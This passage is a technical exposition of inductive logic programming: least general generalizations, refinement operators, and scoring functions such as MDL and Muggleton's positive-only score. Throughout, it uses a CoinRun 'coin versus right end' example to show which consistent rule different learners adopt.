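The argument works for any finite class of rules that is *closed under intersection*, meaning that for any two rules in the class, the rule that gives yes exactly where both do is also in the class. Conjunctions have this property because merging two lists of conditions gives another conjunction. In such a class, intersecting all the rules that cover the positive examples gives the most specific rule that covers them. If the target is in the class, it is one of the rules intersected, so the result gives yes only where the target does.

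Clauses behave similarly under θ-subsumption. Idestam-Almquist notes that every other generalization of the examples is at least as general as their lgg, so the lgg is consistent with the negative examples whenever any generalization is. Muggleton describes the relative lgg as the hypothesis with the fewest "errors of commission", or false positives, among those in its ordering. If the lgg covers a negative example, no single clause in the language fits the data, so either the language is too narrow or a label is wrong.

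### What this predicts

Requiring every feature that the positive examples share rules out wrong acceptances, but it also makes requirements of shared features that have nothing to do with the target. If there are 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of the positive examples independently of the others, the learner's rule contains about 500 false requirements after one positive example. After ten, it contains about one, because each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present in all ten.

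In a medical case from the New South Wales slides, the ten positive examples are X-ray images of the internal carotid artery. After the program adds facts about turns and branches, the lgg requires the artery to have exactly two left branches. The numbers of turns varied between images, so they became variables. The learner would reject an eleventh artery with three left branches, even though ten images can't show whether having two is part of the anatomy or a coincidence of the sample.

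More data of the same kind removes most coincidences, but it can't remove the one in CoinRun, where every positive example is a place that has the coin and is at the right end of the level. A most-specific learner requires both features after the first level and still requires both after a million levels. When the coin is in the middle of a level, no place has both features, so the learner recognizes no goal, which is a mistake of omission, as the guarantee requires.

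One well-chosen positive example is enough to correct it, because the lgg drops every condition that the example fails to meet. Suppose someone adds a level in which the coin lies at c, in the middle, and labels c as a place to reach. The lgg of "both" and the new example drops `right_end(X)`, because c is not at the right end, and keeps "coin".

Negative examples have no such effect. The table assumes that the designers intend "coin" and shows what happens when they add an example to the standard levels:

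| Added example | Label | Consistent rules left | Rule the learner adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin in the middle | yes | coin, either | coin |
| right end without coin | no | coin, both | both |
| both of these | yes and no | coin | coin |

Either example eliminates two of the four rules, but the right end without a coin eliminates only rules this learner would never have adopted. The learner's rule already excludes that case, as any rule that covers only cases the target covers already excludes every correctly labelled negative. Designers who worried that the learner might have confused the coin with the right end could add thousands of levels with an unrewarded right end without changing the rule it adopts.

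To discover the problem, they would have to check the cases the system rejects, since all the cases it accepts are correct.

How soon the learner drops the false requirement that the coin be at the right end depends on how often exceptions occur. If the coin were elsewhere in 1% of the rewarded places, the learner would still have the requirement after 500 independent positive examples with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If there were no exceptions, the learner would always keep it.

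These predictions apply to a learner that stops at the lgg, which Golem does not. After forming a specific clause, Golem drops conditions as long as the clause still excludes the negative examples. On the standard coin levels, it could drop either condition from "both" but not the two together, so it would finish with "coin" or "right end". Other learners may stay closer to the lgg. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can learn to require every feature that stayed constant in training. There are also probabilistic reasons to prefer specific rules when positive examples keep sharing a feature.

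### Where the guarantee fails

The proof applies only if the target is a conjunction, and a target with alternatives is not one. Suppose the designers intend "has the coin or is the right end", and the training set contains one place with only the coin and another that is only the right end. The two places share no feature, so their lgg is `reach(X)`, which accepts every place. The learner was supposed to be cautious, but all its errors are now wrong acceptances.

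Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf point out that a learner can divide the positive examples into groups and take a separate lgg of each. Choosing the groups is difficult. Even three examples can be split into two non-empty groups in three ways, and each split gives its own pair of clauses. A group that mixes examples of different alternatives can give a clause that is too general. If the learner puts each example in its own group, it only memorizes the examples.

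According to the New South Wales slides, Golem picks random pairs of positive examples, computes the lgg of each pair, and keeps the one that covers the most positives without covering any negatives. It then tries to extend that clause with more randomly chosen examples and stops when its coverage no longer grows. Negative examples therefore do influence the result when a rule can have several clauses, because they determine which positive examples the same clause can cover.

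Noise is a problem even when the target is a conjunction. A single example wrongly labelled positive can delete a true requirement. In the coin example, if someone labels an ordinary place as one to reach, the lgg drops both conditions, leaving only `reach(X)`. Later examples can't repair the rule, because the lgg only removes conditions. If 1% of the positive labels are wrong, the chance that 500 of them are all correct is again about 0.7%. Practical systems therefore drop the requirement that the rule be consistent and accept rules that misclassify some of the training examples.

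Finally, there may be no single most specific rule to adopt. Under implication, as the counting example showed, two Horn clauses can have two minimal generalizations and no least one. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf note that this pair does have a least generalization if clauses can have alternative conclusions: for any X and Y, if X is a number, then X + 1 or Y + 2 is a number. Most ILP systems don't allow such clauses. Idestam-Almquist instead weakens the ordering. Under his *T-implication*, which tests whether one clause implies another using only a finite set of terms, every finite set of clauses has an lgg.

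Under relative implication, which takes background knowledge into account, a least generalization may not exist even when no clause contains a function. Boytcheva and Markov can compute one only under extra conditions, such as requiring every variable in a clause's head to appear in its body. When no least generalization exists, a policy of choosing the most specific rule does not determine which rule the learner will adopt, because that depends on which of the minimal rules its search finds.

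## Refinement operators: the rule that search reaches first

An ILP system that does not stop at the lgg has to search. It tests a rule on the examples, changes the rule slightly, tests again, and often stops at the first rule that fits. A *refinement operator* is the procedure that lists the possible changes. Given a clause, a *downward* operator lists some of its specializations, and an *upward* operator lists some of its generalizations. Ehud Shapiro introduced downward operators in 1981 in his program, the Model Inference System.

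If several rules fit the examples, the one the system returns can depend on the refinement operator and the order in which the system tries the refinements.

### Steps down and steps up

Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Existence and Nonexistence of Complete Refinement Operators*, describe a downward operator due to Laird that uses three kinds of step:

- Add a literal whose arguments are all new variables, such as `coin(Y)`.
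- Unify two variables, which means replacing one with the other throughout the clause.
- Bind a variable to a function term with new variables inside, such as `s(Y)`. A constant counts as a function without arguments, so this step also covers binding X to `a`.

A *breadth-first* search tests every clause one step from the start, then every clause two steps away, and so on. In the coin example, a is the right end of a training level, with the coin, and b is an ordinary place. Suppose the language excludes constants and recursion, and the operator tries `coin` before `right_end` and unifies variables before it adds literals. Starting from "reach everything", the search tests four clauses:

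| Steps from start | Clause tested | Covers a | Covers b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `reach(X).` | yes | yes | too general |
| 1 | `reach(X) :- coin(Y).` | yes | yes | too general |
| 1 | `reach(X) :- right_end(Y).` | yes | yes | too general |
| 2 | `reach(X) :- coin(X).` | yes | no | consistent, so stop |

The two middle clauses are true of every place if a coin or a right end exists somewhere. Unifying Y with X makes the condition apply to the place itself. The search returns "coin", but if it had tried `right_end` before `coin`, it would have returned "right end" after the same number of tests. "Both" is four steps from the start, so the search stops before reaching it. If the language allowed constants, binding X to `a` would give `reach(a)` after one step, and the search would return that clause, which fits the two examples but covers only `a`.

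Upward operators reverse these steps. In *Constructing Refinement Operators by Decomposing Logical Implication*, Nienhuys-Cheng, van der Laag and van der Torre (1995) list the reversed steps, which include replacing a constant with a variable, giving some occurrences of a variable a new name, and removing a literal that shares no variables with the rest of the clause. Going up has an extra complication. Let `con(X,Y)` mean that a link runs from X to Y:

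```
cycle(X) :- con(X,X).
cycle(X) :- con(X,Y), con(Y,Z), con(Z,X).
```

The second clause is more general, because a link from X to itself satisfies all three conditions if X, Y and Z are the same point. To get from the first clause to the second, an operator must copy `con(X,X)` twice and then rename variables in the copies. Copying makes the clause longer without changing its meaning.

### Why no operator is ideal

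ILP researchers want a refinement operator to have three properties. It is *locally finite* if it returns a finite, computable list for every clause, which a program needs in order to use it. It is *proper* if it never returns a clause equivalent to the one it started from, so the search does not retest the same rule in another form. It is *complete* if repeated steps from any clause can reach a clause equivalent to each of its strict specializations (or strict generalizations, for an upward operator). A learner with an incomplete operator may be unable to reach the intended rule, however good its examples are.

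Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng proved that no operator, downward or upward, has all three properties for unrestricted clauses under θ-subsumption. The proof needs only one predicate with two arguments and an unlimited supply of variables. For the downward case, let `arrow(X,Y)` mean that an arrow runs from X to Y, and let clause C apply to any network with a pair of points joined in both directions:

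```
C:  flag :- arrow(X,Y), arrow(Y,X).
```

Adding a separate ring of three arrows to the body of C gives a clause D1. Adding a ring of nine instead gives D2, a ring of 27 gives D3, and so on. Each ring can wrap around the one before it, as in ten Cate and colleagues' example, so each clause is more general than the last. But a ring of odd length cannot wrap around a two-way pair, so every clause in the sequence is strictly more specific than C. The sequence therefore becomes more general forever without reaching C.

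No clause is both strictly below C and above every D in the chain. Suppose a clause E subsumes every D, and pick a D whose ring has more arrows than E has literals. Any match of E's literals into that D leaves out at least one arrow of the ring. A ring with an arrow removed is a path, and a path can be folded back and forth onto the two-way pair. So E also subsumes C and is therefore not strictly below it.

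A locally finite, proper operator applied to C returns finitely many clauses, all strictly below C. Each of them fails to subsume some D in the chain, and therefore subsumes no later D either. Far enough along the chain, there is a D that none of them subsumes, so no sequence of steps from C can reach it. The upward proof uses a similar chain, with networks in which every point has arrows to and from every other.

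Therefore, no system can use an operator that is locally finite, complete and proper. Laird's operator is locally finite and complete but not proper. Starting from C, it can add the arrows of a ring one at a time, but the clause stays equivalent to C until the ring closes, so the search has to pass through these equivalent clauses to reach anything new.

Shapiro tried to avoid such detours by keeping only *reduced* clauses, those without redundant literals, and claimed that his operator could still reach every reduced clause. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng disproved this with a counterexample in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*. The counterexample has the same literals as the body of D1 (a two-way pair and a triangle), and the operator can reach it only through clauses that are not reduced. Niblett (1993), in *A Note on Refinement Operators*, found that no natural definition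 of a complete operator avoids producing such clauses.

Designers can also restrict the set of clauses. The chain needs ever longer rings, so a limit on clause size ends the chain. *Completeness and Properness of Refinement Operators in Inductive Logic Programming* (1998) defines an operator with all three properties for a restricted set of clauses. However, the intended rule may be longer than the limit.

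Ferilli's *Toward an Improved Downward Refinement Operator for Inductive Logic Programming* changes the ordering instead. Under *object identity*, different terms in a clause must stand for different things, so a ring of nine can no longer be mapped onto a triangle. In Datalog, a logic language without functions, a downward step then adds one literal and an upward step removes one. This operator has all three properties, and the number of steps between two comparable clauses equals the difference in their numbers of literals.

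### Four systems on the coin levels

Shapiro's Model Inference System receives its examples one at a time. If its current theory implies a negative example, the system traces the error to a clause and discards that clause. If the theory no longer implies some positive example, the system adds refinements of discarded clauses. Suppose it starts from `reach(X)`. The negative example b makes it discard that clause. It then discards each refinement that still covers b, until it reaches "coin" or "right end". If it adds refinements one at a time, it stops with whichever comes first. A version that added every refinement of the discarded clauses at once would keep both, which together make the rule "either".

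A bottom-up system returns "both" if it stops at the lgg, and "coin" or "right end" if it then drops conditions, as Golem does.

Progol, Muggleton's successor to Golem, combines the two directions. It picks a positive example that its rules do not yet cover and builds the *bottom clause*, the most specific clause in its language that explains that example. It then searches from general to specific, considering only clauses that subsume the bottom clause. According to Imperial College London, this search is guaranteed to find a clause in that space with the greatest "compression", a score that weighs how much a clause explains against its length. Progol then removes the examples that the new clause covers and repeats the process.

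For the coin, the bottom clause is "both", and the search chooses among the four possible subsets of its conditions. With enough training levels to justify any rule, "coin" and "right end" have equal compression. The starting example can also matter. If one rewarded place had a coin in the middle of a level and Progol started from it, the bottom clause would not contain `right_end(X)`, so the search could not include that condition in a rule.

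Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton (2009), in *The lattice structure and refinement operators for the hypothesis space*, explain that a refinement operator cannot be complete if it avoids repetition the way Progol's does. From `reach(X)`, eight sequences of four basic steps lead to "both", and a search that followed all of them would waste most of its effort. Progol avoids this by going through the literals of the bottom clause from left to right and deciding once, for each, whether to include it.

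Their example is multiplication, learned from the fact that 1 × 1 = 1. The intended rule subtracts one from the first number, multiplies the result by the second, and adds the second number to that product:

```
mult(M,N,P) :- dec(M,K), mult(K,N,Q), plus(Q,N,P).
```

The addition needs Q, which the multiplication produces. But Progol's bottom clause lists the `plus` literals before the `mult` literals, and the search never goes back to an earlier literal. Progol therefore cannot build the intended rule, although the rule is correct and in its language.

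A default setting can have the same effect. Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton also describe a circuit that adds two binary digits. The intended rule has four variables, but the starting example contains only the values 0 and 1, so the bottom clause has two variables. Progol can split a variable into several and find the rule. Aleph, a similar system, does not split variables by default. With the option turned on, its bottom clause grows to 101 literals, compared with nine for Progol.

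Popper searches whole programs in order of size. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes how it repeatedly generates a program, tests it, and learns constraints from any failure. If the program covers a negative example, Popper removes all its generalizations from the search. If it misses a positive example, Popper removes its specializations.

In their example, Popper searches eight candidate programs for one that finds the last element of a list. The program that returns the first element covers no positive example, so Popper discards it and two of its specializations. The program that returns the second element wrongly gives "m" for "emma", so Popper also discards it and two of its generalizations. The third program tested reverses the list and takes the first element, which is correct. Popper returns it without testing the one remaining candidate.

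Popper uses generality to skip programs, but size determines which solution it returns. Cropper and Morel prove that this solution has the fewest literals, though several may tie. One computational reason for trying small programs first is that they prune more when they fail, as *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes. If heads are counted as well as conditions, "coin" and "right end" have two literals each, "both" has three and "either" has four. "Either" is the most general of the four rules, and Popper would reach it last.

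| Design | Rule returned on the coin levels | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's system, one refinement at a time | coin or right end | order of refinements |
| lgg search | both | the lgg is unique |
| Golem, after dropping conditions | coin or right end | which condition it drops first |
| Progol | coin or right end | order of search among equal scores |
| Popper | coin or right end | which program it generates first |

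### Conditions that no negative example requires

Suppose a learner tests single clauses in order, from fewest conditions to most, and returns the first consistent one. Each condition in the returned clause must then exclude at least one negative example that the other conditions let through. Otherwise, removing that condition would leave a shorter clause that still covered the same positives and excluded every negative. The learner would have tested that shorter clause earlier and returned it.

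*Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* proves a similar result for any system that first minimizes training errors and then length. The paper calls a rule *indiscriminate* if one of its conditions follows from the others for every negative example. Apart from some exceptions for recursion, no best-scoring program contains such a rule. Suppose the designers want a rule for odd numbers below ten, and the negative examples are 2, 4 and 6. The condition "below ten" excludes none of them, so the learner returns "odd" and accepts 11.

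For conjunctions of yes/no features, this search order predicts a kind of mistake. If the designers' rule is a conjunction and the learner returns a different one, the learned rule must lack at least one of the designers' conditions, because a rule that had them all and more would come later in the search. Some possible input therefore meets all the learned conditions but not the missing one, and the learner wrongly accepts it. The lgg learner, by contrast, errs only by rejecting inputs it should accept. The general-to-specific learner can also wrongly reject inputs if its rule includes a condition that the designers' rule lacks. For example, if it returns "right end" when the designers intended "coin", it rejects coins in the middle.

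The two learners also need different examples to correct them. Suppose again that the designers intend "coin":

| Example added to the standard levels | Most specific rule (lgg) | Fewest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| none | both | coin or right end |
| coin in the middle, labelled yes | coin | coin |
| right end without coin, labelled no | both | coin |

The unrewarded right end is enough to correct this learner, though it never affects the lgg learner. If the designers intended "both", only negative examples could help, because every correct positive example already has both features and so would never add a condition. The learner would require both features only after seeing a coin in the middle and a right end without a coin, both labelled no.

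Irrelevant features cause a different problem here than they do for the lgg. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each present in any given example with probability one half, and the intended rule has two conditions. Each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting five positive and five negative examples. The chance that at least one of them does is about 62%, in which case the learner would return a one-condition rule unrelated to the target. With ten examples of each kind, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

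Some evidence from real systems seems to contradict this prediction. Cropper and Morel report that systems which learn one clause at a time, such as Progol, tend to learn rules that are too specific. This is partly because such systems handle recursion poorly. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of learning which points in a network can be reached from which others. Without recursion, a system needs a separate clause for each distance. If it has clauses for distances one to four, it rejects a point five steps away. The prediction applies only when the more general rule is available to the search, and in this example the recursive rule is not available.

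The prediction also assumes that the search keeps going when a step brings no improvement. Cropper and Dumančić describe how TILDE, a system that specializes a clause only when its score improves, can get stuck if the first few steps towards a good clause exclude no negatives. The coin search has this problem, since `reach(X) :- coin(Y)` covers the same places as `reach(X)`. A search that took only improving single steps would never get from there to "coin". Such systems therefore look several steps ahead, which takes more computation.

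### Ties

If two consistent rules are equally deep and no shallower rule fits, the choice between them depends on the order of testing. The system in *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* replaces its best program only when a new one has a strictly better score, so it keeps the first of several tied programs. A search that took predicates in alphabetical order would reach "coin" before "right end". If someone renamed the coin a "token", the same search on the same levels would return "right end".

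This leads to the testable prediction that when rules tie, changes that carry no information about the task, such as reordering the predicates, should affect which rule the learner adopts. The nearest equivalent for a neural network may be changing its random starting weights, and agents trained from different starting weights sometimes pursue different goals.

Depth depends on the predicates the designers supply. If the learner had no `right_end` predicate and had to define it as a place with a wall immediately to its right, "right end" would take more steps than "coin", and the two would no longer be tied.

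### Does gradient descent search in either direction?

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces error on the training examples. Nobody seems to have proved that this process resembles either direction of ILP search, so the comparison below is informal.

Training a network somewhat resembles a general-to-specific search. A network whose answers hardly depend on its input is a little like `reach(X)`, and training makes it depend on features that reduce its errors. Once it classifies every example confidently, there is little pressure for it to depend on anything else. This would suggest that the network omits conditions that aren't needed to exclude the negative examples.

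But gradient descent also strengthens every feature that goes with the right answer, which is closer to how an lgg keeps everything the positive examples share. Consider a logistic regression that predicts the probability of yes from a weight for the coin, a weight for the right end and a constant, all starting at zero. In the standard levels the two features always appear together, so their weights receive the same adjustment at every step and remain equal. A search for the shortest clause, by contrast, has to pick one of the two features.

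As training continues, the model's odds of answering yes on a conflict input approach √(2/N), where N is the number of ordinary places for each right end. This assumes the usual logarithmic error and very small training steps. Let u be the model's total at a right end with the coin, and let −v be its total at an ordinary place. The two weights are equal, so the total on either conflict input is halfway between these, (u − v)/2, and the odds of a yes are e^((u−v)/2). Late in training, u − v changes at a rate proportional to 4e^(−u) − 2Ne^(−v), which is zero when e^(u−v) = 2/N.

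With equal numbers of right ends and ordinary places, this makes the probability of a yes about 59%, so the model weakly follows "either". With ten ordinary places for each right end, the probability is about 31%, and the model follows "both". Adding ordinary places moves the model from the rule at the top of the diamond to the one at the bottom, although all four rules remain consistent with the examples. Neither direction of search predicts this change, because repeating a negative example doesn't affect which clauses fit.

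Large networks differ from this model in many ways, including random starting weights that break the symmetry between the two features. They also lack a refinement operator's guarantee that a downward step can only remove inputs from a clause's coverage and an upward step can only add them. One adjustment of a network's weights can turn some answers from yes to no and others from no to yes. Cropper and Dumančić place even ∂ILP, which uses a neural network to learn logical rules, in a separate group from both top-down and bottom-up systems.

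## Scores that choose between consistent rules

A generality ordering shows how the consistent rules relate, but a learner that must return a single rule also needs a preference among them. ILP researchers usually write this preference as a score, and the learner returns the best-scoring rule. Apart from fit to the examples, a score can reward small size, small coverage or large coverage. In the coin example, "coin" and "right end" are the smallest rules, "both" has the smallest coverage and "either" has the largest.

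A score that measures coverage also uses information that the ordering lacks. "Coin" and "right end" are incomparable in the ordering, but if coins appear in the middle of levels less often than right ends appear without a coin, "coin" covers fewer places. A preference for more or less coverage could then decide between them.

### The case for short rules

Cropper and Dumančić call the preference for small rules an *Occamist bias*, after Occam's razor. ILP systems measure size by counting clauses, literals or bits of description. A neural network has no literals to count, so researchers measure its simplicity in other ways. The usual justification is that the simplest rule that fits the data is the most likely to be right. Cropper and Dumančić also give a more modest version, perhaps closer to what Occam meant: if two rules generalize equally well, we should choose the simpler one because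 simplicity is desirable in itself. That version can't guide a learner's choice when we don't yet know which rules will generalize.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a standard argument for the stronger version, which works by counting rules. A rule counts as bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad rule fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the class contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. For a million rules, ε = 1% and 2,000 examples, this bound is about 0.2%. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million rules its own code, so every rule in a small class has a short description in some code.

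But the bound is the same for every rule in the class, and would be the same for any other million rules the learner had fixed in advance, however long. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) therefore defends only a qualified preference for simplicity. A simpler class of rules gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee is relative to that class, and prior knowledge limits how simple the class can sensibly be. A sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to more complex classes, where the learner has to trade simplicity against fit.

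As with PAC learning, none of this separates the four coin rules on the standard levels.

### Muggleton's score for positive examples

A preference for small rules fails when a learner has only positive examples, because `reach(X)` is shorter than any of the four rules and fits every positive example. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner cannot exactly identify even regular grammars, which are among the simplest kinds, from positive examples alone. The language that contains every possible sentence always fits the examples and has a short description, while the language that contains only the sentences seen so far also fits but has a long one.

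Muggleton (1996), in *Learning from Positive Data*, derived a compromise from probability theory. Suppose a teacher picks a target rule at random and then draws m examples independently from the inputs that the target covers. The learner knows how probable each rule was beforehand (its *prior* probability) and how often each input occurs. Let g(H) be the share of all inputs that rule H covers, and let the size sz(H) be minus the natural logarithm of H's prior probability, so that less probable rules count as larger. The derivation has three steps:

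1. If H is the target, the teacher draws a covered input x with probability D(x)/g(H), where D(x) is the frequency of x among all inputs.
2. The probability of drawing all m examples is the product of these terms, so it contains the factor 1/g(H)^m. If H fails to cover one of the examples, the probability is zero.
3. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior probability of H and divides by the overall probability of the examples. That overall probability and the D(x) terms are the same for every consistent rule, so they form a constant.

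Taking logarithms gives the score:

```
ln p(H|E) = m ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H) + constant
```

The first term favours small coverage and the second favours small size. Only the coverage term grows with the number of examples.

To see how this works for the coin, suppose that 1% of all places have the coin at the right end, 1% have a coin elsewhere and 1% are right ends without a coin. Then g is 0.01 for "both", 0.02 for "coin" and for "right end", and 0.03 for "either". Suppose also that each extra literal, counting heads, makes a rule ten times less probable beforehand. "Both" then starts with a tenth of the probability of "coin", and "either" with a hundredth. (These numbers are invented.)

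Each positive example doubles the probability of "both" relative to "coin". Three examples multiply it by 8, which does not quite make up for the factor of 10. A fourth raises the multiplier to 16, and "both" becomes more probable than "coin".

| Positive examples | coin | right end | both | either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 47.4% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 27.8% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
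| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

In general, "both" overtakes "coin" once m exceeds the difference in their sizes divided by ln(g(coin)/g(both)), which here is ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3. This threshold depends heavily on how common the exceptions are. If coins elsewhere were a hundred times rarer than coins at the right end, each example would favour "both" by only 1%, and "both" would take 232 examples to overtake "coin".

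The first four examples count against "coin" because they would be a coincidence if it were the target. Half the examples should then show a coin away from the right end, and the chance that none of the first four does is 1 in 16. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used the same reasoning to explain how people learn concepts, and called it the *size principle*. In Tenenbaum's number game, people might learn that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to an unknown class of numbers up to 100. All four are both even numbers and powers of two, but that range contains 50 even numbers and only six powers of two from 2 upwards. Four random draws are about 4,800 times as likely to produce these examples from the powers of two as from the even numbers.

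With enough examples, the coverage term outweighs any fixed difference in size. The score then selects "both", which the lgg learner chooses after one example.

Muggleton also proved that positive examples alone can be nearly as useful as a mix of positive and negative ones. Under a particular prior, and if no target covers more than half of all inputs, a learner that maximizes the score on m positive examples has an expected error of at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a similar learner with m positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. With 100 examples, the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%.

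Muggleton then built the score into a version of Progol and tested it on animal classification, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar, with training sets of 5 to 1,280 examples. When all the examples were positive, the program needed fewer of them in the animal and grammar domains but more in the chess domain. Its accuracy did not always rise with more data. In the animal domain, the number of wrong acceptances fluctuated because more examples allowed larger sets of clauses, which are not always more specific.

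### When coverage stops mattering

The coverage term depends on how the examples reach the learner. If inputs are drawn independently of the target rule and then labelled yes or no, the probability of seeing them is the same whichever rule is the target, and every consistent rule predicts all the labels correctly. Only the prior then separates the consistent rules, so the score becomes −sz(H) plus a constant. Muggleton's result for mixed examples assumes this kind of sampling, and its learner picks the consistent hypothesis with the highest prior probability.

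With the invented numbers, "coin" and "right end" would then still rank above "both" however many levels the learner saw. The absence of coins in the middle of levels would still be a remarkable coincidence, but equally so under all four rules.

CoinRun seems closer to this second case, because the program that generates the standard levels does not select places by whether a target rule covers them. A person who picks a few rewarded places to illustrate a goal is closer to Muggleton's teacher. The same examples can therefore support "both" or leave "coin" and "right end" ahead, depending on how the learner assumes they were chosen.

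The learner's assumptions about the wider population also matter. If the learner treats the standard levels as a fair sample of all places, it will estimate that conflict inputs never occur. All four rules then have the same coverage, so the coverage term can't separate them under either kind of sampling.

### Bennett's case for the weakest hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett argues for large coverage in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). Bennett represents a hypothesis as a set of basic statements that must all be true. Its length is the number of statements. Its *extension* consists of every set of statements that contains it and could be true. Its *weakness* is the size of that extension, so a weak hypothesis rules out little.

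A task in this system consists of some situations and the decisions that are correct in them. A hypothesis is correct for a task if the decisions it allows in those situations are exactly the correct ones. The learner finds a hypothesis that is correct for a small task, and generalizes if that hypothesis is also correct for a larger task that includes the small one. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally probable.

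Suppose N decisions lie outside the known task, and a hypothesis allows k of them. In the proof, Bennett counts 2^N possible tasks, one for each subset of the N decisions, and says the hypothesis generalizes to 2^k of them, one for each subset of the k decisions it allows. The probability of generalizing is then 2^k/2^N, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis.

In experiments on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest ones. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) describes this as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but 1.1 times the rate is an improvement of only 10%.

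The coin example suggests an objection to the counting. If each yes counts as a decision, the two unseen combinations of features give N = 2. "Either" allows both decisions, "coin" and "right end" allow one each, and "both" allows neither. The formula then gives probabilities of 1 for "either", 1/2 each for "coin" and "right end", and 1/4 for "both". These probabilities can't be right if the larger task includes all four combinations, because only one of the rules can then be correct. If the designers intended "coin", for example, "either" gives a wrong yes at a right end without a coin.

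The formula counts that case as a success because "either" allows every correct decision. Bennett's definition is stricter. So is the one in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which uses the same formalism and requires the allowed outputs to match the correct ones exactly. By that standard, each of the four rules is correct for one of the four ways to label the unseen combinations. If those ways are equally probable, each rule has a 1/4 probability of being correct. Mitchell's argument relies on this even split, which gives a learner no reason to prefer weak rules or short ones.

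The claim that "either" is the weakest rule is also debatable. If a rule must answer yes or no at every place, each of the four rules allows exactly one answer per place, so all four are equally weak. "Either" is weakest only if we count just the yes answers.

Bennett says that the result depends on accepting the formalism and on tasks being uniformly distributed. The second assumption is strong. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally probable, the target covers half of them on average, but according to Muggleton, most targets in ILP cover less than half of all inputs. A goal location in a video game covers an even smaller share.

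Bennett's argument against length is independent of this counting. If the vocabulary contains every possible statement, every hypothesis has a one-statement equivalent, so shortness alone can't make a hypothesis generalize. In the coin example, someone could define a single predicate for "has the coin and is the right end", and "both" would become as short as "coin". Bennett suggests that short hypotheses often generalize well in practice because vocabularies are limited, and processes such as natural selection favour vocabularies in which weak constraints have short forms.

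### Seven cost functions on a thousand tasks

Older ILP systems used their scores to guide a step-by-step search, which might never reach the best-scoring rules. Any comparison of the scores was therefore also a comparison of search methods. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, removed this complication by extending Popper to return a hypothesis with provably the lowest cost. They ran it without a time limit on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, chess endgames, game rules and text editing. The 2025 preprint of the study defines the seven cost functions:

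| Cost function | What the learner minimizes |
|---|---|
| Error | all mistakes on the training examples |
| ErrorSize | all mistakes, then the number of literals |
| MDL | the number of mistakes plus the number of literals |
| FnFp | missed positives, then accepted negatives |
| FnFpSize | missed positives, then accepted negatives, then literals |
| FpFn | accepted negatives, then missed positives |
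| FpFnSize | accepted negatives, then missed positives, then literals |

MDL stands for *minimum description length*, the principle that the best hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and of the data.

A rule that fits the training examples perfectly produces no false positives or false negatives, so Error, FnFp and FpFn give all four coin rules the same score. The other four functions can separate them only by size. None of the seven measures how many unseen inputs a rule covers.

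A learner that minimizes the MDL score may also reject every consistent rule if it has little data. With a single rewarded place, returning no rule scores 1, for one missed positive, while "coin" scores 2, for its two literals. With at least three rewarded places and two ordinary ones, "coin" and "right end" have the lowest scores.

The cost function ErrorSize, which uses size to break ties, ranked first in 15 of the 25 domains, compared with 10 for MDL and 7 for Error, counting ties for first place. Using size this way did not raise average accuracy, which was 87% for ErrorSize, 88% for Error and 83% for MDL.

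Adding a preference for small size to Error lowered accuracy by 4% on the Alzheimer's drug tasks and raised it by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule. Across the study, minimizing size made a statistically significant difference on synthetic data, where it usually helped, but not on real data. Hocquette and Cropper's explanation is that people often build synthetic tasks around simple rules. If so, minimizing size helps because the designers also favored simplicity, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit on tasks that were not designed this way.

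The best score also depended on the amount of data. With fewer than ten positive examples, ErrorSize did better than Error, and MDL did badly because a rule that covers only a few examples may add more to the description length than it removes. On the satellite task, which has nine positive examples, the learner using MDL learned nothing. With more than 100 positive examples, MDL was the most accurate of the seven scores. FnFp and FnFpSize, which give priority to covering the positive examples and so tend to produce general rules, did best with fewer than 100.

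These accuracies can't show which cost functions would avoid an unintended rule like "right end". Unless a data set came with its own test examples, Hocquette and Cropper split the available examples at random. Two features that always occurred together in the training examples would therefore usually have occurred together in the test examples too.

### Longer messages and mixed votes

When all the examples are positive, MDL has the same weakness as a plain preference for short rules. The clause `reach(X)` makes no mistakes and has only one literal, so its total description length is shorter than that of "coin". *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by also counting the length of the message needed to identify the examples.

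Suppose the possible inputs are the numbers from 0 to 9 and the examples are 2, 3 and 5. The rule "prime" covers four of the ten numbers, and there are four ways to choose three of those four, so identifying the examples takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A rule that covers all ten numbers allows 120 ways to choose three, so identifying them takes 6.9 bits. The extra bits penalize broad rules much as Muggleton's coverage term does.

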